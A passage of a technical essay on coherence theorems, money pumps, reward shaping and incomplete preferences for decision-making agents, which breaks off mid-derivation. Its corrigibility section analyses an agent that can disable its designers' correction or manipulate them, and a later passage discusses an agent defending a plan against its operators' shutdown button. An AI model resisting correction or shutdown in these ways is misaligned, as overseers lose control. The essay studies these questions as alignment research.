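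The following policy for the corridor looks erratic because the agent moves right from the middle at one time and left from the middle at the next. With two steps remaining (t = 0), it moves from left to middle and from middle to right. With one step remaining (t = 1), it stays on the left and moves from middle to left. It stays on the right at both times.

| Starting point | Agent ends on | Agent could also have ended on |
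|---|---|---|
| Left, t = 0 | Left | Middle, right |
| Middle, t = 0 | Right | Left, middle |
| Right, t = 0 | Right | Left, middle |
| Left, t = 1 | Left | Middle |
| Middle, t = 1 | Left | Middle, right |
| Right, t = 1 | Right | Middle |

Left and right have arrows to each other and to middle, but no arrows leave middle, so the graph is not strongly connected. A utility of 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle explains every choice, so the agent acts as if it wants to avoid ending in the middle.

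Changing a single choice makes this policy incoherent. If the agent instead moves from the left square to the middle at t = 1, the graph gains an arrow from middle to left and becomes strongly connected. The agent's behaviour from t = 0 does not change, because no starting square leads it to the left square at t = 1. Complete runs from every starting square would therefore never show the changed choice.

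The graph also limits what an observer can infer about the goal. Two final states belong to the same group if one can follow arrows from each to the other. Every utility that explains the policy gives all members of a group the same number. In the original corridor policy, the groups are {left, right} and {middle}. In their proof, Wentworth and Lorell sort these groups so that arrows between groups only lead downwards, and use each group's position in this order as its utility.

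The proof also covers policies with memory if we draw the arrows separately for each history. It does not apply directly to random transitions, where the agent chooses among lotteries over final states.

### Reversals and longer cycles

Wentworth and Lorell state their theorem in terms of inconsistencies rather than this graph. They define an inconsistency as a reversal between two options, in which the agent moves to A from one state and to B from another, although both states allow either move. Any value function that explains both choices must satisfy V(A,t) = V(B,t), where t is the arrival time, so the final states reached from A and B must have equal utility. Several reversals can connect more final states in a chain. By their theorem, the incoherent policies are exactly those whose reversals connect all the final states.

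Taken literally, this definition misses longer cycles. The agent with the cookie, the carrot and the pizza never reverses a choice, because it faces each pair only once. For example, it chooses between cookie and carrot only when it holds a cookie. By the definition, it has no inconsistency, although only a constant utility explains its choices. Wentworth and Lorell treat any cycle as a further inconsistency later in their proof, but their definition doesn't include longer cycles. The graph form does, because a route between two nodes can have any length.

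They also say that the result extends easily to policies that are only approximately optimal. A simple version follows from the graph. If the agent always ends within ε of the best utility attainable from its starting point, utility can rise by at most ε along any arrow. If one can get from any node to any other in at most d arrows, the highest and lowest utilities differ by at most dε. An incoherent policy can therefore be nearly optimal only for a goal that assigns nearly the same utility to all final states.

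The same inequality gives a lower bound on an incoherent policy's largest shortfall. If the utilities have a range of r, then from some starting state the agent falls short of the best utility it could reach by at least r/d. For the agent that can go anywhere but never moves, d is 1, so it gives up the entire range when it starts in the worst state. For the food cycle, d is 2, so any utilities with a range of 2 give a largest shortfall of at least 1. With utilities of 2 for the cookie, 1 for the carrot and 0 for the pizza, the agent gives up 1 when it exchanges the cookie, 1 when it exchanges the carrot and nothing when it exchanges the pizza.

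### How to treat ties

All these verdicts depend on how an agent may choose between options it values equally. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* considers two rules. Under the strict rule, an agent must choose at random whenever several options have the highest value, so if it always makes the same choice, an observer can conclude that the chosen option is strictly better. Under the lenient rule, an agent may break ties as it likes, but a constant value function does not count as an explanation. The toy theorem uses the lenient rule.

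Under the strict rule, the food cycle would require the cookie to be worth more than itself, so no value function explains it. Under the lenient rule, the cycle requires only these three foods to have equal value. Suppose there is a fourth state, an empty plate, from which the agent takes a cookie when it could have left the plate empty. A utility of 1 for each food and 0 for the empty plate then explains the whole policy. The agent still cycles through the foods, but it passes the lenient test because it prefers food to no food.

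This decision greatly changes how many policies pass. Suppose there are ten states, one step remains, and the agent can go from any state to any of the ten. There are then 10¹⁰ possible policies. The graph has arrows from every state that the agent chooses somewhere to all the others, so it is strongly connected only if the agent chooses each state from exactly one starting state. Only 10! = 3,628,800 policies, or about 0.04 per cent, do this and fail the lenient test. Under the strict rule, only ten policies pass, because the agent must go to the same best state from everywhere.

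The strict rule is too demanding when there are more steps. With two steps left in the same environment, the agent can still reach the best final state from any state it moves to. All ten options therefore have the same value, so the rule requires the agent to choose among them at random. Every policy without randomness fails, including one that goes straight to the best state and stays there. This is a good reason to prefer the lenient rule for long processes.

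The lenient rule has the opposite weakness, since a single consistent preference is enough for a policy to pass. The number of groups in the graph is more informative than a pass or fail. It is the largest number of different utilities that an explanation of the policy can assign. The policy that never moves has one group, and the agent with the foods and the empty plate has two.

A reply to Wentworth in the discussion below *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* suggests another finer test, for processes that end when the agent reaches one of several exits. An observer would check three things:

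- whether the agent always takes the shortest path to the exit it chooses;
- whether, for each pair of exits, the agent always goes to one unless the other is closer by at least some fixed number of steps;
- whether these comparisons rank all the exits it uses.

A practical measure would allow a few contradictions. However, this test assumes that the agent wants to finish early. A utility that depends only on the final state gives the agent no reason to hurry, so an agent that takes a detour to its favourite exit can fail this test and still be perfectly coherent in Wentworth and Lorell's sense.

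### Environments in which every policy passes

A reversal or a cycle can occur only if different routes lead to the same state. In a comment on the toy-environments post, Dylan Xu described an environment where this never happens. It is a forest in the graph-theory sense, so the agent can never return to a state it has left, and at most one path leads from any state to another.

Every policy is coherent in such an environment if the agent has some choice about where to end. Let x be the final state that the agent reaches from the start. An arrow into x would require a point from which the agent could reach x but ends somewhere else. Every point from which x can be reached lies on the only path to x, which the agent follows. So no arrow leads into x, and the graph is not strongly connected. If there are several starting states, each has a separate tree with no arrows to the others.

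Every policy passes even the strict test. To show this, we can find the earliest point from which the policy leads to each final state, and assign higher utilities to final states with earlier points. The final state that the agent reaches from any point then has a strictly higher utility than every other final state it could have reached from that point.

Xu's comment concerned language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each state is the text so far and each action adds a token, no two routes lead to the same text. Every language model is then coherent whatever it writes, which Xu found unsatisfying. Describing the environment by what the text is about or what it causes could make the test informative again, but someone would first have to decide which texts count as leading to the same state.

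A reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* illustrated how coherence depends on what the final state records, using a building with two prize rooms, A and B, and two entrances. The agent goes to room A if it came in through the front door, and to room B if it came in through the side door. If the final state is just the room, the graph has arrows from A to B and from B to A, so the policy is incoherent. If the final state also records the entrance, there are four final states. "A by the front door" has an arrow to "B by the front door", and "B by the side door" has an arrow to "A by the side door", but no arrows connect states with different entrances. The same policy is then coherent. Wentworth agreed with this analysis.

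Steve Byrnes, another reader, added the case of an agent that always starts in the same state of a tree-shaped environment. Whatever path it takes, it could have been trying to reach that path's endpoint. The environment does not have to be a tree if an observer judges only the moves that the agent actually makes. When the agent has a single starting state and its actions have certain outcomes, it ends in exactly one final state, and a utility that favours this state explains the entire run. An observer can therefore never refute coherence from a single run and has to know what the agent would do from other points, as the altered corridor policy also illustrates.

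The real world is arguably a forest too, because the laws of physics preserve information, so everything an agent does leaves some trace in the exact state of the world years later. Byrnes gives the example of a preference never to use one's little finger, which is in principle equivalent to an immensely complicated preference about the positions and speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050. He considers this an irrelevant technicality, because different routes do lead to the same result as far as anyone can measure. For example, an agent that cares only about what a historical ledger records in 2050 could do as it pleases for 25 years and then alter the ledger. If nobody could ever alter the ledger, Byrnes would describe the agent as having preferences about its whole path, with the ledger as a way of implementing them.

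Wentworth replied that the theorem assumes an agent that observes the entire state, which no real agent can do at the level of molecules. Agents with partial observations would need a different theory. Whether a policy counts as coherent under this theorem depends on how coarsely one describes the states. A description that is too fine makes every policy coherent, and one that is too coarse can make sensible behaviour look incoherent.

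### Who decides what an outcome is?

Two objections to the theorem concern this choice of description. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post argued that they assume most of what a coherence theorem should prove. Such theorems usually start with preferences and derive a utility function, whereas Wentworth and Lorell start by asking whether the agent maximises a utility over final states. The graph form addresses part of this objection, because one can draw the graph from the agent's choices alone, and the proof constructs a utility from it whenever a suitable one exists. But the theorem still assumes that only the final state matters, and the agent's choices cannot justify this assumption.

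Wentworth replied that the assumption picks out the cases he cares about. Any behaviour can be explained by some utility function, but usually one that depends mostly on details close to the agent. He argued that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must approximately maximise a utility over distant things. The theorem still constrains behaviour if a few intermediate times carry rewards, as long as there are long stretches without any. The reader accepted that long-term planners are more worrying, but saw a large gap between having preferences about some distant resource and relentlessly maximising it. The theorem does not close this gap, because it proves only that some non-constant utility exists, and that utility could be just a preference for not ending in the middle of a corridor.

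The other objection comes from a 2025 forum discussion about what makes an agent a utility maximiser, *What do people mean when they say that something will become more …*. The opening post describes someone who prefers a red apple at odd hours and a green apple at even hours. A trader could make money by swapping apples with this person every hour. Accepting those trades seems irrational, but only if the person cares about money and has no real preference for different fruit at different times. Wentworth named the toy theorem as his standard answer to such puzzles. When the poster asked whether a "reasonable" goal was therefore one about some future state of the world, Wentworth said yes.

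A participant in the same discussion replied with the example of a fruit bowl containing cherries, plums and oranges. Which fruit they take depends on what they ate recently, so over a week they choose each fruit over each of the others. They are not confused, and they don't regret buying more fruit. Their preferences are not about kinds of fruit. An apparent cycle in someone's choices may therefore only mean that the observer has described the outcomes wrongly.

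If the final state is the fruit in hand, this person's policy has arrows in all directions and fails. If the state also includes what they ate before, the policy can pass. *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on a prior judgement about which differences between outcomes an agent may sensibly care about, and the toy theorem relies on the same judgement when someone chooses the states. In a board game or a robot simulator, the rules or the software largely determine the states. For a person or a language model, the observer has to choose them, so a verdict of incoherence is no more reliable than the observer's description.

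### An agent that accepts any correction

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner applied similar reasoning to *corrigible* policies, which people might actually want an agent to have. An agent with a corrigible policy lets its designers replace that policy with any other they choose, and does not manipulate them.

Turner's example has ten steps and three positions, A, B and C, and the agent's reward depends only on its final position. The agent starts at B. On the first step it can move left, move right, do nothing or take the "disable" action. If it disables correction, it can move freely among the three positions for the remaining steps. If it does anything else, the designers replace its policy with one that goes to A, so it ends there regardless of its preferences.

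Suppose first that the utility depends only on the final position. An agent that accepts the correction gets u(A), while one that disables it gets the highest of u(A), u(B) and u(C), because it has enough time to reach any position. Accepting is therefore optimal only if A has the highest utility, and even then disabling is equally good, since the agent can go to A without the correction. Turner calls an agent weakly corrigible if accepting is one of its optimal choices, and strictly corrigible if disabling is never optimal. No utility of this kind makes the agent strictly corrigible. If the three utilities all differ, A has the highest in a third of their possible orders, and only these make the agent weakly corrigible. In those cases the correction does not change the final position, because the agent would go to A anyway.

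The designers, however, want an agent that they can redirect to any position. It should also accept correction if the new policy goes to B or to C. These demands require each of A, B and C in turn to have the highest utility:

- correction towards A: u(A) ≥ u(B) and u(A) ≥ u(C);
- correction towards B: u(B) ≥ u(A) and u(B) ≥ u(C);
- correction towards C: u(C) ≥ u(A) and u(C) ≥ u(B).

Only a constant utility meets all of them. We can combine the three cases into one process by adding a starting state for each correction the designers might intend. The graph then has arrows from each position to both of the others, so it is strongly connected. An agent that can move freely among three states but always stays put has the same graph. Neither agent's own goal influences where it ends up, since the first always ends where its designers send it and the second always ends where it started.

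Turner also considered utilities that depend on whether the agent disabled correction. There are then six possible final states, since each of the three positions has a corrected and an uncorrected version. A utility of 1 for every corrected state and 0 for every uncorrected one makes the agent strictly corrigible towards A, B and C. But if the environment changed so that the designers would leave the agent alone unless it manipulated them into correcting it, the agent would manipulate them, because it values being corrected for its own sake.

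One could try to balance the utilities so that the agent gains nothing from manipulation. For example, suppose an agent in a hallway should go to the right end if a switch is set to R and to the left end if it is set to L, without ever touching the switch. Since it could always flip the switch and go to the other end, its choices produce arrows in both directions between "right end, switch at R" and "left end, switch at L". These two final states must have equal utility, and all others can have less. The policy is coherent under the lenient rule for ties, but flipping the switch is just as good as leaving it alone. When a reader proposed a balanced utility for Turner's own example, Turner likewise objected that manipulation would still be among the optimal choices.

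Turner wrote in 2023 that the narrow technical claims of this work were correct but irrelevant to making AI systems safe, because real policies are not optimal and a reward used in training is not the trained agent's goal. His objections limit what the example can predict about trained systems, but they don't affect the proof about final-state utilities.

Koen Holtman, who had designed corrigible agents, objected to the restriction to final states. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not specify what an outcome is, so an outcome could be the final state or the whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions over all ten steps. Turner's proof works only if outcomes are final states. If utility can depend on the trajectory, one can start with any utility over final positions and subtract a penalty larger than that utility's range from every trajectory that contains "disable".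 Accepting correction towards A, B or C is then strictly optimal, and the agent can still prefer some positions to others.

Turner had mentioned a penalty of this kind himself, but regarded it as a crude prohibition, not a real solution. Holtman replied that designers may need such prohibitions. He sees corrigibility as a preference about the methods an agent uses, not the state it ends up in, which would explain why a utility function over final states cannot capture it.

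Holtman is right that the impossibility disappears if each outcome includes the full trajectory, but it disappears for every other policy too. No two routes then lead to the same outcome, so the environment becomes a forest like Xu's. Each policy has a non-constant utility that explains it, including the policy of never moving and the policy of exchanging a cookie for a carrot.

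## What is the sure loss when nobody is betting against the agent?

An agent with an incoherent policy pays no fees in the processes described so far, so its loss is not obvious. If the transition probabilities are known, a short argument gives a counterpart to the money pump. This argument also covers actions with random outcomes, which the graph of final states cannot handle.

### Choices that cancel out

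At any state and time, we can compare the action the agent chooses with one it rejects. Either action, followed by the rest of the policy, leads to each final state with some probability. Subtracting the rejected action's probabilities from the chosen action's gives a vector d with one entry per final state, and these entries sum to 0. For a final-state utility u, the chosen action's expected utility exceeds the rejected action's by u·d, the sum of u(x)d(x) over all final states x.

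A policy is optimal for u exactly when u·d is at least 0 in every comparison. If no single change of action helps, the policy's expected utilities satisfy the zero-reward Bellman equation, so no combination of changes helps either.

In some comparisons d is 0, because both actions lead to the same chances of every final state. Such choices reveal nothing about the goal, so we can leave them out. For the others, Gordan's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about linear inequalities, leaves two possibilities, which exclude each other:

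- Some utility u makes every chosen action strictly better than the rejected one, so u·d > 0 in every comparison.
- Some weights λᵢ, none negative and not all zero, make the comparisons cancel, so Σᵢ λᵢdᵢ = 0.

The proof uses the same geometric argument as the Dutch book theorem. If the convex hull of the difference vectors contains 0, some weighted average of them is 0, so the comparisons cancel. No utility u can then make every u·dᵢ positive, because their average with the same weights is 0. If the hull does not contain 0, let u be its closest point to 0. Every difference vector extends at least as far in the direction of u as u itself, so u·dᵢ ≥ |u|² > 0.

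However, the weights and the separating direction have swapped roles. In the Dutch book theorem, the weights are probabilities that justify the agent's prices, and the separating direction gives the bookmaker's stakes. Here the separating direction is a utility that justifies the agent's choices, and the weights describe the pump.

For example, suppose a process has three starting points, one step and three final states, X, Y and Z. The agent chooses X over an even chance of Y or Z, chooses Y over X, and chooses Z over X.

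| Starting point | Chosen | Rejected | Change in X | Change in Y | Change in Z | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Even chance of Y or Z | +1 | −½ | −½ | 2 |
| 2 | Y | X | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Z | X | −1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

With these weights, each of the three columns of changes sums to 0. An agent that faces the first choice half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time ends in X half the time and in Y and Z a quarter of the time each. An agent that made the opposite choice every time would end in each final state just as often as the first agent does. If the first agent's actions each carried a fee and the opposite actions were free, the first agent would pay the fees without changing how often it reaches each final state.

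The agent prefers both Y and Z to X and never has to compare Y with Z, so its preferences among sure outcomes contain no cycle. The conflict appears only when the gamble is included, because transitivity and independence then require the agent to prefer an even chance of Y or Z over X. A test that looked only for cycles among final states would miss this conflict.

Gordan's theorem tests whether some utility makes every choice strictly best. The lenient rule for ties requires only a non-constant utility that makes no choice worse than its alternative. A policy fails this easier test exactly when non-negative combinations of its difference vectors can produce every shift of probability among the final states. They can in the example, where the second choice shifts probability from X to Y, and twice the first choice plus the third shifts it back. So only a constant utility explains the policy.

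When actions have deterministic outcomes, each difference vector is an arrow in the graph of final states. The weights cancel when the arrows form a cycle, and the lenient condition becomes the requirement that the graph not be strongly connected.

### When cancellation becomes a loss

A trader can turn the example into a money pump. The agent starts with a ticket that will give it Y if a coin lands heads and Z if it lands tails. It pays a fee to exchange the ticket for X. The trader then tosses the coin and offers to exchange X for Y after heads or for Z after tails, and the agent pays a second fee to accept. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent ends up with what the ticket would have given it, minus two fees.

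An agent that knew the whole scheme would keep its ticket. In a Markov decision process, the agent takes its later actions into account when it compares its options at the first exchange. Keeping the ticket and exchanging it lead to the same chances of Y and Z, but exchanging it costs money, so a policy that accepts the exchange is dominated. This trader therefore profits only from an agent that judges each exchange as if it were the last.

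An agent can incur losses without a trader exploiting it. Arbital cites an example from Steve Omohundro, in which someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. This person will waste a lot of money on taxi rides between the three cities. The driver doesn't need to know the passenger's preferences, and the loss could be fuel or time instead of a fare.

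The inconsistent policy loses money only if the actions it chooses cost more than the ones it rejects, and it saves money if they cost less.

The agent must also visit the states where it makes the conflicting choices. If it starts only at points 2 and 3 in the example, it pays to get Y or Z instead of X, which makes sense for an agent that likes X least. If all three starting points are equally common, it could save two thirds of its fees without changing its chances of any final state, by always taking the gamble at point 1 and accepting X half the time at points 2 and 3.

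A similar saving is possible in longer processes. Suppose the agent has some chance of reaching every state and time with a positive weight, and each chosen action costs more than its alternative, including all later costs. Before each run, a second agent draws one of the weighted comparisons at random, with probability proportional to its weight divided by the first agent's chance of reaching that state at that time. The second agent takes the rejected action if it reaches that state at that time, and otherwise follows the same policy. The changes in how often each final state is reached then cancel, so the second agent reaches every final state as often as the first does, at a lower expected cost.

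This loss is weaker than a Dutch book, in which the bettor loses in every outcome. Here the two agents have the same overall chance of reaching each final state, but they may reach different ones in any given run. For a single agent to lose money repeatedly within one run, the process must also let it return to a state where it has already paid. When outcomes are certain and there is only one starting state, the agent's actual choices can never cancel, because some utility function always explains a single run.

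Economists use a test of rational choice that already includes costs. Afriat's theorem says that when someone buys bundles of goods at known prices within a budget, their choices are consistent with maximising a utility function exactly when they satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. The axiom forbids any cycle of revealed preferences in which the buyer could have bought another bundle in the cycle for less than they spent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes this test for the choices of AI models and de Finetti's test for their probabilities. It also warns that a model can pass both with a terrible prior and a terrible utility function.

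### The agent that circles for rewards

Reinforcement learning has its own well-known pump. An agent rewarded only at a distant goal may take very long to find that goal, so designers often add rewards for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm tried to train an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

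Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small version of the problem. The bicycle has four positions in a row. Each move forward or back gives a reward of −1, and moving from the last position to the goal gives 100. A bonus of 3 for each forward move is meant to help the agent find the goal. But a move forward and back now gives a total of 2 − 1 = 1, and without a discount factor, the agent can repeat this indefinitely, so it can always get more reward by delaying the goal.

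This agent is consistent, since it does exactly what it is rewarded for. The designer set inconsistent rewards, which add up to a positive total for a trip that ends where it began. The designer also bears the loss, because the bicycle never reaches the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the bonuses that avoid this problem. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a *potential*, to each state. The bonus for moving from s to s' by any action is

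F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal also has 9, and γ is 1. A forward move still earns a bonus of 3, but a backward move now incurs a penalty of 3. The round trip costs 2, as it did originally. A direct ride to the goal earns 106 instead of 97, and the difference of 9 is the same for every route from the first position to the goal.

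Klassen proves that such bonuses are safe by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for the original action values. This gives the Bellman equation for the process with bonuses, whose action values are Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The same subtraction works for the values of any policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

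Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. For any bonus that does not have this form, there are transition probabilities and original rewards for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. The course notes *Inverse RL* point out that this result assumes that the transition probabilities can be anything. In a particular environment, other bonuses can be harmless. A bonus for leaving the starting state changes nothing if the agent can never return there, but it creates a pump if the agent can return and collect it again. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to the rewards that preserve the optimal policies.

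Klassen notes that the best attainable values would be an ideal potential, because all the values in the process with bonuses would then be 0 and easy to learn. The designer does not know these values in advance, but can estimate them. In one grid world, each move earns a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, so a reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

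Using values as potentials also completes the analogy between value functions and betting prices. Suppose each entry V(s,t) is the price of being in state s at time t. In a process with no per-step rewards, a move from s to s' then earns V(s',t+1) − V(s,t). The zero-reward Bellman equation holds exactly when the best action has an expected profit of 0 in every state and at every time. A coherent value function is therefore a list of prices at which someone who buys a position, takes the best action and sells the resulting position expects to break even.

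In the corridor's incoherent list, the left square is priced at 7.6 with two steps left and, wrongly, at 12 with one step left. If the agent trades at these prices, a trader can buy its position for 7.6, stay on the square for one step and sell the position back for 12. The agent ends up where it would have been by staying put, but 4.4 poorer. This is a Dutch book against the value function, and the loss is certain because staying always succeeds. When a move can fail, the trader profits only on average, unless the trader can also bet on the move's outcome at the known odds.

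### Must an agent have a utility function?

Wentworth considers it a common misunderstanding that coherence is about trades and money pumps. He argues that an agent constantly faces choices even if nobody ever tries to exploit it, and that any strategy that is not dominated must be coherent. His toy theorem with Lorell involves no trades, but it also leaves out any resources that choices might use up. It therefore proves that a policy has no non-constant goal, not that the agent wastes anything. The agent does waste resources if the conflicting choices use them up and it actually faces those choices, and Wentworth is right that this doesn't require a trader.

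Elliott Thornley makes the more basic objection that no theorem shows that an agent must pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Representation theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's do not prove that an agent suffers any loss, and Dutch book arguments do not constrain preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments for the axioms are not theorems, because they rest on assumptions that an agent may not satisfy.

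A critic replied with a small theorem about an agent that has a price for every switch from one possible world to another and never pays a net amount over a sequence of switches that ends where it began. If this agent would pay to go from a first world to a second and from the second to a third, it must demand money to return from the third to the first. The critic concluded that coherence theorems do exist. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that it rules out only cycles of strict preference. The theorem also assumes completeness, as the critic had acknowledged, because the agent has a price for every switch. The critic then agreed that no coherence theorem exists on Thornley's definition, though he found the definition odd.

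The substantive question is therefore whether an agent can have incomplete preferences without being worse off for it. A lack of preference can mean two things. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if an extra dollar is added to it. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls the second case a *preferential gap*, and the completeness axiom rules it out.

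An agent with gaps in its preferences has no single utility function, but it can have a set of them. It prefers one option to another if no utility function in the set ranks the first lower and at least one ranks it higher. Nau showed in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) that dropping the completeness axiom from a standard system of axioms yields a convex set of expected utilities instead of just one.

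The pump against such an agent uses three options, A, B and A+, where A+ is a slightly better version of A and the agent has a gap between B and each of the other two. The agent starts with A+, exchanges it for B, and then exchanges B for A. Neither exchange goes against its preferences, but it ends with A when it could have kept A+. Unlike in the academic's circle of contracts, nothing compels the agent to make either exchange.

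Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, the agent must keep B. The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if these are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Such an agent would not pass up an option if everything available later were worse.

### Two pizza lovers and a contract

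Wentworth had himself once argued that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies. He and Lorell withdrew this claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), where they model an agent with gaps as two people who must share a pizza and can each veto any change of topping. The post includes cheese and sausage as the worst and best toppings, but the argument depends on the three in between:

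| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If those are the only changes offered, a mushroom pizza never becomes a pepperoni one.

A contract made in advance can help them both. Suppose that in 40 of 100 cases they have mushroom and can switch to anchovy, and in the other 60 they have anchovy and can switch to pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they end up with 40 mushroom pizzas and 60 anchovy pizzas. If John gives up his veto and David gives up his in 40 of the 60 anchovy cases, they end up with 60 anchovy and 40 pepperoni. John's total utility rises from 140 to 180 and David's from 220 to 260.

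In terms of difference vectors, "mushroom over anchovy" and "anchovy over pepperoni" add up to "mushroom over pepperoni", which neither person wants. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps has an incentive to fill them by committing in advance, and will then maximise a utility function. They present the argument as a sketch. It assumes, for instance, that both people have the same beliefs about future offers.

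In the comments, Thornley blamed the veto rather than the gaps, because the two people judge each offer as if nothing would follow it. He proposed that an agent should look ahead and reject any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by every utility in its set and better by at least one. It may choose any of the remaining sequences. Thornley called this the *Caprice rule*, after a similar rule of that name by Brian Weatherson for agents with several probability functions. Following this rule, an agent that knows it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni won't stay with mushroom. An agent that doesn't look ahead will never notice that it missed the pepperoni, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. A designer who does look ahead could still decide to complete that agent's preferences, but Thornley regards this as a different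 argument from the usual one.

Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley extended the rule to this case. If there is an even chance that someone will later offer pepperoni for anchovy, and the agent would accept with probability p, then taking anchovy now is a lottery that gives pepperoni with probability 0.5p and anchovy otherwise. The agent compares this lottery with mushroom, and whichever it chooses, it does not take an option that it considers worse.

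The extension answers Wentworth's objection about unknown offers, but Wentworth also said that in all of Thornley's examples the agent is indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them. Thornley conceded that this remains a problem for anyone who wants the gaps to last, because the rule does not make the agent resist a commitment that would remove them.

### A rule that depends on the past

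Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proved theorems about these rules. It distinguishes an agent whose preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss from one that never accepts a sure loss, even when its preferences allow it. The stronger property requires a rule that Petersen calls *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, under which the agent picks any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan strictly dominated earlier.

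Petersen assumes that no cycle of "at least as good" comparisons contains a strict preference. Under certainty, even an agent that never looks ahead then avoids pumps that would compel it to lose. An agent that looks ahead and follows the full rule also avoids pumps in which the loss is optional. With uncertain events, the result holds for an agent that picks the plan that looks best at each point, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards from its own future choices does not need this condition. However, Petersen shows that backward reasoning can still fail with a similar rule that leaves out the comparison with earlier plans.

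Such a rule can make the policy depend on more than the current state. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has a preferential gap between either kind of A and either kind of B. It may start at any of four points. From the first, it can take A+ or move to a state M, where it must choose between A and B. From the second, it can take B+ or move to M. At each of the other two, it only chooses between two versions of the same option.

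| Starting point | Final states within reach | Agent ends in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+, A, B | B |
| 2 | B+, A, B | A |
| 3 | A+, A | A+ |
| 4 | B+, B | B+ |

In M, the agent must take B if it has turned down A+, and A if it has turned down B+, so its policy is not a function of the state and time alone. The policy becomes a function of the state and time again if the description of M includes the rejected option.

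This agent never ends with anything worse, by its own preferences, than what it could have had, but it fails the test for coherence. Its choices give a cycle of arrows from B to A+ to A to B+ and back to B, so only a constant utility over the four final states explains them. If the final states also included information about the rejected option, a non-constant utility could explain the policy, but then the agent would appear to care about its own past.

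The four choices also have no net effect on where the agent ends up. If each starting point is equally likely, the agent reaches each final state a quarter of the time, and it would do the same if it made the opposite choice at every starting point. If each option it chooses carries a small fee, it could therefore pay the fees without changing how often it reaches each final state. Petersen's rule prevents this if the agent plans before chance selects the starting point, because a cheaper plan with the same results is then available. If the agent plans only afterwards, it never compares the four cases, and every fee can look acceptable. To avoid the loss, it needs a plan that covers situations that never arise in its own run.

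A policy that depends only on the state can avoid these dangers by maximising one utility from the agent's set. It would then take A+ from the first starting point unless B had higher utility. But an agent following this policy behaves exactly as if its preferences were complete.

### Do the gaps survive?

A reader of *Why Not Subagents?* suspected that the Caprice rule leads to the same result more slowly, since every choice between incomparable options adds a preference that the agent must then respect. Petersen calls this concern *trammelling*. In Petersen's example, a hungry and thirsty mule cannot compare hay with water. Once it walks towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but this does not mean that it prefers hay, since it might go to the water if it faced the same choice again.

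Petersen also considers agents that discover new choices along the way. If these only offer new routes to outcomes the agent already knew about, it can choose as freely as before. If new outcomes appear, it may lose some of that freedom, but never all of it. Suppose the outcomes fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but none in different classes. It can then always choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. This proof assumes transitive preferences and no chance events.

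Wentworth replied that this removes the problem by definition. As he understands the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that favour this plan, so all the trammelling happens at once. He was thinking of Thornley's proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down, which relies on gaps in the agent's preferences between outcomes in which someone presses the shutdown button at different times. An agent that commits to a plan in which nobody presses the button might defend that plan against its operators. Petersen answered that the gaps are only one part of the proposal, and that other requirements are supposed to prevent such plans.

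Wentworth then asked what the agent's *revealed* preferences are, by which he meant whether it would ever spend resources to get the button pressed or to keep it unpressed. Petersen replied that one choice reveals little, since an agent that picks B over A may prefer B, be indifferent, or have a preferential gap between the two.

Both are right, since a complete ranking can explain any single run under certainty, as Wentworth suggests, while the policy in the table shows that there may be no complete ranking that explains what the agent would do from all its starting points. But neither point settles whether an agent with gaps in its ranking would leave the button alone. Petersen had not yet worked out how the rule would combine with Thornley's other requirements.

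## Does every policy maximise some reward?

In every test so far, the agent receives reward only when the process ends. Without this restriction, we can justify any value function and any policy by choosing a suitable reward. Critics of coherence arguments have concluded that we can't predict anything about what an agent will do just from knowing that it is coherent.

### A reward for any value function and any policy

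Take any table of values V(s,t), however it arose. Let the final-state utility be the table's last column, u(s) = V(s,T), and let the agent earn the following reward whenever it is in state s at time t:

r(s,t) = V(s,t) − maxₐ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) V(s',t+1).

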